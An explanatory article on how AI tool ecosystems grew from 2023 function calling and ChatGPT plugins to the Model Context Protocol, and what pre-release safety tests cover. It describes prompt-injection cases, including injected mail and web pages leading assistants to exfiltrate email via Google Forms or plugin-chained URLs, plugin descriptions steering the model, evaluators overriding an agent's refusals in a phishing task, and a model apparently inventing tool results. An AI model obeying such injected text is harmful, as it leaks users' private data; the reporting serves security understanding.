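# The growth of AI tool ecosystems after release, from function calling to computer use

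## Models, tools and what a safety test covers

An AI tool ecosystem is the outside software that language models can use, such as search engines, mailboxes, databases, payment services, web browsers and whole computers. Most of it developed between 2023 and 2025, when AI companies and independent developers connected these tools to models that had mainly answered questions in text. They did this through function calling, plugins, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), browser agents and computer use, among other methods. Developers usually run safety tests before they release a model, but much of this software arrived afterwards. How much an early test reveals about a model with later tools depends on what the test covered and what the tools change.

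A language model takes in text, and in newer versions images, and produces text. OpenAI explained in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the announcement of its first third-party tools, that a model can do nothing else on its own and that another process has to carry out any instructions in the text. If a model writes "delete the file", the file stays in place until a program acts on those words.

A scaffold is the program that prompts a model and carries out the actions it names. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical one. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with a goal and a list of the kinds of action available. The model may write out some reasoning, then names its next action in text. The scaffold parses that text, carries out the action, such as running a command or loading a web page, and adds the action and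 its outcome to the prompt. It then sends the longer prompt back, and the loop repeats until the model returns an answer or gets stuck. A tool is the software that the scaffold runs at the model's request, in this case the command line or the browser.

Authors make these distinctions differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) counts tools as scaffolding, while *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides what surrounds the model into a "harness" and a "scaffold". Distinguishing tools from scaffolds is useful because they often come from different suppliers.

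The scaffold of an assistant that summarises a person's mail might have one tool, which fetches messages, and one integration, which is the working connection to that person's account, including the credentials it uses. Suppose the developer then adds a tool that sends messages. This is an action tool, meaning that it changes something outside the model, while the first tool only reads. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what it writes, stay the same. But a bad output that would previously have given the owner a poor summary can now be emailed to someone else, such as the owner's employer.

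The new tool also lets strangers put text in front of the model, because the scaffold places incoming mail in the same prompt as the owner's request. This allows prompt injection, in which the model wrongly follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. In *Prompt injection*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) illustrated the danger with a prototype phone assistant that could search its owner's mail and send replies. A stranger's message might tell the assistant to forward the three most interesting recent emails to an outside address, then delete them and the message itself. Willison saw little harm in tricking a program that only shows its output to the person who typed the trick, but the same flaw becomes dangerous once the model can trigger tools. Mail is an especially bad case, as Willison notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, because one tool supplies both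 private data and text from anyone who knows the address, so an attacker then needs only a way to send the data out.

That route can exist without anyone granting it on purpose. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (January 2026) describes an attack on Superhuman's commercial mail assistant. The user asked only for a summary of recent mail, but an injected message led the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's Google Form. The product's security rules let it load images from a Google domain, and a request to load an "image" from that domain could fill in a form. Superhuman issued a fix, but the case shows that a list of a product's official tools can understate what the model's surroundings permit.

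### Capability and affordance

The usual words for what did and did not change in the mail assistant are capability and affordance. The second comes from the psychologist J. J. Gibson, who used it for what things allow someone to do with them, such as a trail that one can walk. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, apply it to AI. The affordances of a system, in their definition, are the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" available to it. They then distinguish three senses of capability:

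- Absolute capabilities are all the behaviours a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot saved in cold storage is still absolutely capable of chatting.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system without internet access is not contextually capable of browsing the web.
- Reachable capabilities add whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but with a browser it could find a calculator, which puts the sum within reach.

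On this account, sending mail was already an absolute capability of the mail assistant, and the new tool made it a contextual one. The tool probably added more than one reachable capability, since the assistant can now email people who have other kinds of access and ask for it.

A tool supplied with documentation can raise an AI system's absolute capabilities even when the model's weights stay the same. OpenAI placed documentation for every enabled plugin in the prompt so that the model could work out how to call it. Sharkey and colleagues treat such prompts as part of the AI system, and warn that documentation for hacking software could give a system offensive skills that the model alone lacks. Their view that greater affordances leave absolute capabilities constant is true of a tool connected without documentation, but tools are rarely connected that way.

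Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, distinguish an affordance from the permission to use it. For example, a mail integration might be technically able to send messages from the first day but lack permission to do so. Since sending a message requires both, counting permissions as affordances does little harm.

It is harder to say whether a model that can write working code but has nowhere to run it is capable of running a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a similar case, in which a trained tennis player is miles from any court and has no racquet or ball. She has the general ability to serve because of her training, but lacks the specific ability because she has no court or equipment. By analogy, the model has the general ability to run programs but lacks the specific ability to run one now.

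The analogy is loose in one respect, because a player given a racquet hits the ball herself, whereas a model given an interpreter still does not run the code itself. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) address this by identifying a language model with its core function, which turns a list of tokens (fragments of text) into a score for each possible next token. Everything else, including an outside system that executes the model's code, belongs to the background conditions. A model then has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The coding model would succeed only with an interpreter in the background, so whether it has the capability depends on which background conditions the question assumes. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary between the model and its background as largely a matter of convention, and allow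 that very complex scaffolding may amount to a new model. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, instead treats executing code as a capability of the whole system and the system's components as affordances, so attaching an interpreter adds a capability to the system.

Someone deciding whether to attach a code interpreter to a model needs to know how well the model could use one. Skill at writing code is weak evidence of this, because using an interpreter also involves reading error messages, changing the code and trying again. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues built in 2023 often proposed plausible plans and carried out many single steps, but consistently failed to overcome the difficulties that came up in complex tasks. A test in which the model writes code but never sees the result doesn't measure how well it responds to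 errors. Even when a released model has no interpreter attached, users can still run its code by pasting it into a terminal.

### What a safety evaluation covers

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or will do serious harm, usually before release. Sharkey and colleagues expect it to be easier to establish what a model can do, because one setting in which it shows a dangerous ability is enough, while a claim about what it tends to do needs a representative sample of settings. They concede, however, that behavioural tests can show that a system has a capability but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one. This limit matters because, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out, people use capability results for purposes ranging from tracking progress to providing assurance of safety. Assurance depends on the model failing to show dangerous capabilities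 in tests, and those failures are informative only if the evaluators tried hard to get it to succeed.

That effort, called elicitation, includes writing better prompts, searching for prompts automatically, training the model further and giving it tools. Kinniment and colleagues even edited refusals, because they wanted to measure their agent's ability rather than its inclination. When the agent declined steps of a phishing task, human overseers replaced the refusal with a sentence announcing a plan and let the model continue from there. They did this ten times in one run, for about 6% of the agent's actions.

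Developers publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's or product's tests and safeguards. Many also set a danger threshold, a level of ability to cause severe harm at which they require stronger safeguards. Regulators can set one too. Kinniment and colleagues studied one such level, "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system reaches it to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines, and change strategy when one fails. Their agents completed only the easiest of twelve related tasks. Nearly all of these abilities require a tool, such as a payment account, a cloud service or a command line. A result below such a threshold therefore applies to the model with the particular tools it had in the test.

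The tested configuration is the model together with the tools, permissions and scaffold used in its evaluation. Kinniment and colleagues state that their results describe the agents they built and put no upper bound on the risk from the underlying models. Their GPT-4 agents used either a pre-release version or the model that OpenAI offered to developers on 14 March 2023. OpenAI announced plugins nine days later. Kinniment and colleagues say in a footnote that the GPT-4 versions they tested did not support plugins, and that the versions that did might produce more capable agents.

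Researchers disagree about how far safety results carry over from one configuration to another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts benchmarks by the access they grant: text only, a fixed set of tools, an open set of tools, or planning with memory. It warns that a model that is safe in text may be unsafe with tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against the assumption that a bare model's answers predict its behaviour inside a scaffold, but describes its evidence as preliminary and the question as open.

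Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, reports the largest measurement among these works, testing six models on four benchmarks that cover bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. Two of the scaffolds moved the pooled safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. Gringras links that drop to the splitting step, which removed the multiple-choice options from most of the calls. The averages also hid large differences between models. Under the splitting scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on sycophancy, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better on the same items. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own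 test. The benchmarks scored answers to questions, so they are poor evidence about what happens when a model gains the power to send mail or spend money. But the results do count against assuming that a change of scaffold won't affect one model's score because it didn't affect another's.

### Three ways access widens after a test

A developer can give a model a new tool without changing its weights, as with the mail assistant's outbox, or train a new version for a new interface, for instance to read screenshots and move a mouse pointer. An outsider can also attach a tool through an existing interface, as companies did when they wrote plugins for ChatGPT and as anyone can now do with an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI applications through the Model Context Protocol.

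Only training changes a model's weights. A newly trained version is a different model whose absolute capabilities may have shifted, and the old evaluation describes the previous version. Adding a tool, whether from the developer or a third party, leaves the weights unchanged, so what evaluators learned about them remains true. However, the configuration in use no longer matches the one tested, and the tool's documentation may elicit behaviour that no test prompt did.

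The routes also differ in how likely the developer is to notice the change. A new version usually gets a new name or number, which gives the developer an occasion to test again. A developer at least knows about the tools it adds itself, but may never hear of those that outsiders attach to the model through a public interface.

Real releases can mix these routes. The footnote about GPT-4 implies that plugins ran on separate versions of the model, so an announcement that looks like new tools for an existing model may also involve new training. Improvements to the scaffold belong with tools because they don't change the weights either. Kinniment and colleagues list them, along with fine-tuning and custom tools, as a way for more dangerous agents to arise from the same base model.

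### Main releases, March 2023 to December 2025

The MCP dates come from *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), an anniversary post by two of the protocol's lead maintainers.

| Date | Release | Access it added |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins (OpenAI) | Third-party services, a browser that could read pages but not submit forms, and a Python interpreter without internet access |
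| June 2023 | Function calling (OpenAI) | Structured requests that a developer's own code runs |
| November 2023 | GPTs (OpenAI) | Custom versions of ChatGPT that can call outside services |
| October 2024 | Computer use, in beta (Anthropic) | Control of a computer through screen, mouse and keyboard |
| November 2024 | Model Context Protocol (Anthropic) | An open standard for connecting any compatible application to tools |
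| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | A browser agent for everyday web tasks |
| March 2025 | MCP remote servers and authorisation | Tools that run on other companies' machines |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Browser, command line and connections to user accounts in one product |
| September 2025 | MCP Registry, in preview | A public catalogue of MCP servers |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | A web browser with an agent built in |
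| December 2025 | MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation | No new access; the protocol moves to a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation |

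## Function calling and plugins in 2023

A scaffold has to find the model's next action in the text the model writes, and in early 2023 that text could take almost any form. A model might put the command in the middle of a paragraph of explanation, misspell the tool's name or leave out a value. With function calling, the developer gives the model a list of functions, and to use one, the model outputs a request in an agreed format that ordinary code can read. OpenAI added this to its API in June 2023, and most later ways of connecting models to software follow the same pattern.

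### The function-calling loop

The format is JSON, a plain-text notation for labelled data that most programming languages can read. Take a calendar assistant whose developer has written a function, `create_event`, that adds an entry to the user's calendar. The developer describes it to the model like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "description": "Add an event to the user's calendar",
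  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title":   {"type": "string"},
      "start":   {"type": "string", "description": "Local date and time"},
      "minutes": {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["title", "start", "minutes"]
  }
}
```

The part under `parameters` follows JSON Schema, a standard for stating which fields a piece of JSON must have and what type of value each one takes. The function's actual code appears nowhere in the description. The scaffold sends the description to the model along with the user's request, say "Book lunch with Anya next Tuesday at noon". It also has to supply the date, here Thursday 15 June 2023, because a model has no clock. The model can answer in ordinary words or return a call, which looks like this in slightly simplified form:

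```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Lunch with Anya",
    "start": "2023-06-20T12:00",
    "minutes": 60
  }
}
```

The model worked out the date, and because the user never said how long lunch would last, it filled in an hour. Nothing has happened to the calendar yet. The developer's code now reads the call, checks that the function exists and that the values make sense, logs in with credentials that the model never sees, and tries to add the event. Suppose the user is busy at that time. The code returns a result:

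```json
{
  "created": false,
  "reason": "Overlaps with Dentist, 11:30 to 12:30"
}
```

The scaffold adds this result to the prompt, labelled as a function's output, and runs the model again. The prompt now contains the request, the call and the outcome, so the model can tell the user about the dentist and suggest 12:45. If the user agrees, the model returns a second call with the new time, the code books it, and the model confirms the booking.

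The model could also have made the second call without asking. The format allows this, so a developer who wants the user to approve each booking has to add that rule. The model can ignore the rule if it is only in the prompt, but code that runs the function can enforce it whatever the model writes.

The developer alone decides which functions to offer. OpenAI's servers receive each function's name, description and fields as part of the prompt, but not the code behind them, and nobody at OpenAI has to approve a function before a model can call it. The description can omit much of what the code does. `create_event` might also email an invitation to Anya or pay a deposit to a restaurant, and the schema would look the same. A developer who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware doesn't send its maker even the schema. A company testing a model before release therefore can't test it with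 the functions that developers will later attach, only with examples that it expects to resemble them.

### ChatGPT plugins

ChatGPT users got a packaged version of this loop before developers did. OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March 2023, nine days after it released GPT-4. To make a plugin, a company wrote two files about a web service that other programs could call. The first, the manifest, contained the plugin's name, its login method, the address of the second file and two descriptions of the plugin, one for people and one for the model, which didn't have to match. The second file was an OpenAPI specification, which listed the service's addresses, what each one did and what data it needed in a standard format.

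*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reproduces the manifest and specification for the travel site Kayak's plugin. The manifest's description for the model is one sentence about searching for flights, stays and rental cars. The specification lists an address for flight searches and fields such as the flight's origin, with a note that the service will approximate the origin if it isn't specified. When a user switched the plugin on, ChatGPT put the description and the list of addresses into the prompt. The model then chose an address and filled in the fields, and OpenAI's software sent the request to Kayak's server. The reply went back into the prompt, and the model used it to write an answer. The request could include details the user hadn't typed, such as their country and state.

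In the calendar example, one developer writes the description, runs the loop and holds the credentials. With plugins, OpenAI ran the loop, an outside company wrote the description and ran the service, and the user chose which plugins to combine.

The first twelve ChatGPT plugins came from Expedia, FiscalNote, Instacart, Kayak, Klarna, Milo, OpenTable, Shopify, Slack, Speak, Wolfram and Zapier. Zapier's business is linking other services together, so its plugin alone could give ChatGPT access to a user's mail, files and Slack messages. OpenAI hosted two more plugins itself, a web browser and a code interpreter. It also published the code for a retrieval plugin, which an organisation could run on its own servers to let ChatGPT search its documents.

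OpenAI tightly limited the two tools it hosted. The browser worked in text and made only GET requests, the kind that fetch a page, so it couldn't submit a form. The code interpreter ran Python in a sandbox, an isolated environment with temporary disk space, and a firewall kept the code off the internet. OpenAI called the lack of internet access the right "initial tradeoff" and described third-party plugins as its safety-first way to connect models to the outside world.

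The third-party plugins didn't share the limits on the browser and interpreter, so those limits were a poor guide to what ChatGPT could do once a user had added other plugins. Kayak's flight search used POST, the kind of request that web forms typically use, and OpenAI let plugins change a user's data as long as their makers built in a confirmation step. Even a GET request can send data to a server by including it in the requested address, as happened in the attack on Superhuman's mail assistant. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that restricting the browser to GET requests reduced certain risks without eliminating them.

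OpenAI loosened both limits in its own products in 2025. Operator, released that January, could click, type and submit forms in a browser. ChatGPT agent, released in July, combined a browser with a command line, so the model could download a file from the web and run code on it. By 2026, OpenAI's developer documentation, *Plugins*, featured a plugin that controls the Chrome browser and another that controls Mac apps.

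OpenAI widened access to plugins in stages in 2023, beginning with a small group of users and developers from a waitlist, partly because its own testers had found ways to misuse plugins that lacked safeguards. The public release began on 12 May, according to Losey's *Testing a Red Team's Claim of a Successful "Injection Attack" of ChatGPT-4* (2023).

### Training models to call functions

Some developers built their own tool-calling loops before OpenAI offered function calling. The game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, an open-source program, at the end of March 2023. It took a goal from the user and prompted GPT-4 to reply in a fixed JSON format containing a command, such as a web search, and its arguments. OpenAI hadn't trained the model for this format, and such programs had to handle malformed replies and calls to tools that didn't exist.

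With *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), published on 13 June, OpenAI moved much of the work of calling tools from the prompt into the model. It had fine-tuned two new versions, `gpt-4-0613` and `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613`, to detect when a request needed a function and to answer with JSON that fits the function's description. Its examples included turning "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday" into a call to a mail function, and a question about last month's orders into a database query. In another example, the developer describes a function that takes a list of people, gives the model a Wikipedia article, and keeps the labelled names it returns as arguments, without needing to run the function.

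In *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates*, Willison (2023) described the function-calling loop as effectively an implementation of ReAct, an earlier pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions, but with models trained to carry it out. Developers disagreed about how much the training added. In Latent Space's *Emergency Pod* (2023), recorded that week, host swyx called the release incremental because developers had long used prompts to get JSON from models and to make them choose from a list. Willison valued it more, having tried to build the pattern himself and found it quite difficult to get a model to ask for the right function at the right time. Auto-GPT's developers also informally reported better accuracy after switching to the new model versions.

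The training didn't make calls fully reliable. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, pointed out in the same discussion that OpenAI had relied entirely on fine-tuning. It could have restricted the model's output to valid syntax, as some developers were already doing with open models. Without that restriction, a model could still return broken JSON or invent a function, so the developer's code had to check for both.

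Swyx and Willison can both be right. GPT-4 could already call tools in March, as Auto-GPT and the agents of Kinniment and colleagues had shown, so function calling wasn't a wholly new capability. But an agent that makes twenty calls in a row fails if any call goes wrong and it can't recover, so a modest gain in reliability per call can make a large difference over a long task. If each call succeeds 90% of the time, all twenty succeed about 12% of the time. If each succeeds 98% of the time, all twenty succeed about 67% of the time. A test of the March version could therefore miss a real change in what the June version could finish.

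Many applications changed model versions without any action by their developers. Those that requested `gpt-4`, rather than specifically the March version, were due to move to the June version on 27 June, two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI first planned to withdraw the March versions in September 2023, but after customer feedback it kept them available until at least June 2024. In a note of 20 July, it said that most of its metrics had improved but that performance on some tasks might get worse.

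The release also let any developer with access to the interface attach their own functions without approval. Until then, according to Latent Space, plugins had been available only to subscribers paying $20 a month, who could choose from about 400 approved plugins and enable three at a time.

OpenAI warned these developers about what functions might return, citing a proof-of-concept exploit in which instructions in untrusted data from a tool's output could make the model perform unintended actions. It advised them to take information only from trusted tools and to have the user confirm any action that affects the outside world, for example before the application buys something, sends a message or publishes a post.

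Both parts of this advice have weaknesses. A trustworthy tool can pass on text from an untrustworthy source. In the calendar example, the word "Dentist" entered the prompt because it was the title of an existing event, and anyone who can send the user an invitation can write such a title. Willison worried in the podcast that people asked to confirm actions would learn to click "OK" on everything, as they do with cookie banners. Confirmation works best when requests are rare and specific, which is hard to arrange for an assistant that takes many small actions a day.

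Other companies soon offered the same loop. Anthropic added tool use to Claude as a beta feature with Claude 2.1 in November 2023 and made it generally available in May 2024. Google's Gemini supported function calling when it opened to developers in December 2023. Each company used its own labels and message formats, so developers had to build a separate integration for each assistant they wanted their service to work with. MCP's designers later addressed this problem.

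### Text from one plugin, action by another

OpenAI's warning in June followed a demonstration in May by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. He had noticed that when ChatGPT read a web page through one plugin, text on the page could make it use another plugin that the user hadn't asked for. In his first example, described in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* on his blog, Embrace the Red, a page caused ChatGPT to search for flights through the Expedia plugin. The search did little harm beyond wasting some time.

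He then combined Zapier's plugin with WebPilot, a third-party plugin that fetched web pages. Text on a page led ChatGPT to retrieve the user's latest email through Zapier, summarise it, and ask WebPilot to load a web address with the summary attached, which sent the summary to whoever ran the server at that address. Willison (2023) called it the first working example he had seen of a plugin attack that stole private data, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*.

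Both plugins worked correctly, since WebPilot fetched the pages it was told to fetch and Zapier read mail for an account whose owner had given it permission. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority can be tricked into using that authority for someone who lacks it. Rehberger named the plugin version "cross plugin request forgery", after cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser send commands to another.

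*ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* describes how a Tom's Hardware journalist reproduced the first part of the attack. He added a line about flights to Hawaii to a copy of one of the site's articles and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT gave a correct summary through WebPilot, then started a flight search without asking. This confirms that content retrieved through one plugin could trigger another, but it doesn't independently test the theft of mail.

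Zapier responded by requiring the user to confirm such actions while logged in. Rehberger considered the login essential because an attacker's text could also tell ChatGPT to click a confirmation link in the chat. But the change protected only Zapier's users. Rehberger wanted ChatGPT to stop one plugin from calling another by default, and to show users which plugin it was about to call and what data it would send.

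*Plugin Vulnerabilities*, a later Embrace the Red post, counted 445 approved plugins. Of these, 51 used OAuth, a standard that lets users give a service access to an account without sharing their password, so they could probably act on a user's behalf. The post tested a few and found more with the same weakness, including one that let a malicious web page create code repositories in a user's GitHub account. The tested plugins weren't a random sample, so the results can't show what share of the 51 were vulnerable.

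The attack also shows why approving plugins one at a time couldn't show whether they were safe together. The danger came from combining WebPilot, which read strangers' web pages but had no access to mail, with Zapier, which had access to mail but didn't need to read those pages. Users chose which plugins to combine, and with 445 available and up to three allowed in a conversation, there were about 14.6 million possible sets of three.

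### A study of the plugin store

Iqbal and colleagues examined the store more systematically. They downloaded the manifests, specifications and privacy policies of the 268 plugins available on 6 June 2023. They also listed ways in which plugins, users and the platform could attack one another, starting from known attacks on phones, websites and smart-home devices. They read each plugin's files for signs that one of these attacks was possible, then installed the suspicious plugins in ChatGPT and tested them. They revised the list whenever they found a new possible attack or ruled one out.

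The researchers counted 37 plugins that could manipulate users, 35 that could harvest their data, and 27 that could take over their accounts on other services. Fourteen could capture all requests on some topic, 12 could intercept requests meant for another plugin, and six could take control of the ChatGPT session. A plugin can fall into several of these groups, so the sum of the figures isn't the number of risky plugins. The researchers didn't mount attacks, and they stress that these risks may come from bugs or poor design rather than malice. The counts don't show how often anyone used these opportunities for harm.

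Some of the problems also occur in other app stores. Two plugins for managing remote servers asked users to give the plugin's maker access to their machines, in one case by providing a password or private key. PDF Exporter, which turned conversations into documents, sent the text to its own server, including the user's login details, although its privacy policy stated that it collected no personal information. The store also listed two plugins named Upskillr with the same code but different hosts.

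Other problems came from using ordinary language as the interface. AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, had an instruction in its description for ChatGPT to always reply in English. ChatGPT normally replies in the language of the question, but when the researchers enabled AMZPRO and asked in Urdu for a description of a pair of shoes, ChatGPT answered in English without calling the plugin. This is a small, harmless example of the effect of tool documentation that Sharkey and colleagues describe.

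Plugin descriptions also affected which company got the customer. Expedia's description instructed ChatGPT to use its plugin for "ANY user's travel-related queries". When two rival travel plugins were also enabled, ChatGPT used Expedia's without asking which one the user preferred. In another test, the researchers specifically asked to shop through the plugin of Tira, a beauty retailer, but ChatGPT sent the request to Jio, a third-party plugin that covered the same shop. A conventional program that calls Tira's address reaches Tira, whereas ChatGPT's choice depended on how the model interpreted the two plugins' competing descriptions.

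The model may also have made up what a plugin returned. Asked for shoes from two shops, ChatGPT listed the same products for both. The links for one of the shops, Tira, didn't work, and Tira probably doesn't sell shoes. Iqbal and colleagues think the model invented the results but couldn't rule out a fault in the plugin. If they are right, users can't assume that an answer credited to a tool came from it.

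The researchers told OpenAI about their findings before publishing. OpenAI thanked them but concluded that the issues posed no security risk to the platform, and referred those about the model itself, such as invented answers, to a different forum. The researchers replied that users and plugins were at risk too. At least one plugin's maker told them it had already reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI hadn't fixed it. The dispute is partly about whether the platform includes the plugins in OpenAI's store. A plugin that asks for a user's private key puts the user at risk even though it doesn't compromise OpenAI's servers.

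### From plugins to GPTs, apps and plugins again

Third-party plugins didn't catch on as OpenAI had hoped. Willison's *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* (June 2023) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said plugins did not yet have product-market fit, meaning clear demand. Willison himself used OpenAI's browser and code interpreter every day, but had not become a regular user of any third-party plugin. He liked another developer's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on the website, while people who don't know find a chat hard to steer.

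OpenAI introduced GPTs on 6 November 2023. These are custom versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and, optionally, reference files and "actions", which call outside services much as plugins had. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen the same day. People could make a GPT without writing code, and they had made more than 3 million by the time the GPT Store opened on 10 January 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. Most of these shouldn't count as additions to the tool ecosystem, because a GPT can consist of nothing but instructions and many of the 3 million were never public.

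OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* reports that OpenAI told users GPTs now had all the features of plugins. The plugin store held just over 1,000 plugins at the end, up from 12 when OpenAI announced plugins a year earlier. Gizmodo wrote that developers had built "thousands", which may include plugins that never reached the store.

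GPTs differed from plugins in at least one way. Users had been able to combine three plugins from different companies in a conversation, but each GPT was "its own silo", as Timms (2026) puts it in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*. Timms, whose company sells integrations for ChatGPT, considers this a loss of convenience, but the separation also made it harder for users to combine tools in the way Rehberger had exploited.

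Third-party services returned to ChatGPT under their own names on 6 October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) lists seven launch partners: Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Figma, Expedia, Spotify and Zillow. Only Expedia had been among the twelve partners in 2023. The apps had far more potential users than plugins did, because they were available on both free and paid accounts and ChatGPT had over 800 million users, according to OpenAI. They weren't yet available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI built the apps on MCP so that developers could also run them in other products that supported the standard. ChatGPT could suggest an app during a conversation, and it prompted the user to connect the app before first use.

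OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), dated 17 December, announced a directory of apps and opened submissions to all developers, with a review before publication. OpenAI replaced that directory with a "Plugin Directory" on 9 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). The term "plugin" is now broader than it was in 2023. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes a plugin as a package that can contain skills, which are written instructions for a task, and one or more connected apps. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* schedules the standard retirement of GPTs for 11 December 2026 and encourages their makers to move to plugins.

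The new plugins can do what the calendar assistant in the worked example does. Since 27 October 2026, iCloud users on every ChatGPT plan have been able to connect their mail and calendar, find emails and update events, according to OpenAI's *Versioonimärkmed* (2026), the Estonian edition of its release notes. The same product therefore reads text from strangers and can change the user's data. Timms reports that users can choose how often ChatGPT asks before it acts, from "always ask" to "never ask".

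ChatGPT now uses an installed plugin automatically whenever it seems relevant, and some plugins can start a task without a new message from the user. OpenAI's examples are a document changing or someone replying in a thread. The user sets the conditions in advance, but may not be watching when the model reads the new text and acts on it.

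## The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared set of messages that replaces the separate adapters each company's function-calling format required. According to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025), it began with David Soria Parra, an Anthropic engineer who was tired of copying code between Claude's desktop app and his code editor. In the summer of 2024 he pitched an open protocol to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers, and they spent the next few months building it. He told Latent Space that he had recognised an "M times N problem", in which each pairing of M applications and N services needs its own adapter.

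Suppose five AI applications each need to work with 200 services. Without a shared protocol, every pairing of application and service needs its own adapter, for a total of 5 × 200 = 1,000. With one, each application and each service implements its side of the protocol once, for a total of 5 + 200 = 205 implementations. A sixth application would need 200 more adapters without the protocol but only one more implementation with it. For a single application, the protocol saves nothing, since it replaces 200 adapters with 201 implementations.

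Soria Parra and Spahr-Summers took the idea from the Language Server Protocol, which solved the same problem for code editors. An editor that supports it can use any compatible program to check and complete code in a given language.

The arithmetic overstates the saving somewhat, because developers would have started with the most popular pairs and never written all 1,000 adapters. It also counts only the software that developers write. Each of the 1,000 possible pairings still needs a user's permission, and usually credentials, before it works.

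### A session step by step

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the AI application, such as Claude's desktop app or the code editor Visual Studio Code, and it contains the scaffold. The host creates a separate client for each server it connects to, and that client handles the connection. The server offers the tools and can also offer reusable prompt templates and data for the model to read.

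Take the calendar assistant again, but suppose the company that runs the calendar has written an MCP server for it. The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server's reply contains a description of each tool, such as this one:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "description": "Add an event to the user's calendar. Call find_events first to check for clashes.",
  "inputSchema": {
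    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title":   {"type": "string"},
      "start":   {"type": "string", "description": "Local date and time"},
      "minutes": {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["title", "start", "minutes"]
  }
}
```

An MCP tool description is almost the same as the function description a developer would have written in June 2023. The host combines the tools from all its servers into one list and puts their descriptions in the model's prompt. If two servers both offer a tool called `search`, the host has to tell them apart, for instance by adding the server's name to each tool's name.

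The model reads the descriptions as text, in the same prompt as the user's request. In the description above, the first sentence states what the tool does, and the second is an instruction to use a different tool first. The format doesn't separate instructions from descriptions, and a model will probably follow the instruction. That helps when the server's author knows the best way to use the calendar, but an author with other aims can put instructions there too.

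When the user asks for lunch with Anya, the model outputs an ordinary function call. The model doesn't need to know anything about MCP, because the host works out which server offers the tool and has the right client send the request. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_event",
    "arguments": {
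      "title": "Lunch with Anya",
      "start": "2026-12-08T12:00",
      "minutes": 60
    }
  }
}
```

The host can ask the user for approval before sending the request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. It also recommends showing the user the arguments first, since a call can send out private data, as happened with the email summary stolen in Rehberger's plugin attack. Both recommendations are worded as "should" rather than "must", the term technical standards use for requirements, so a host that never asks the user still complies with the protocol.

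Developers do turn approval off. In OpenAI's current guide, developers connect a model to a remote server by providing little more than a name, a description, an address and an approval setting. The example sets approval to "never" because the server only searches public documentation, but OpenAI advises developers to use approvals when sharing sensitive data.

A host might also want to ask the user only about risky tools. Servers can attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves, but the specification requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The specification can't determine which servers a host should trust.

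After approval, the server does the work and returns a result or an error, which the host adds to the prompt as in function calling. The server can also ask the user for input during a call, such as a missing detail or confirmation that it should delete a file. MCP's designers call this elicitation, a word that has a different meaning in safety testing.

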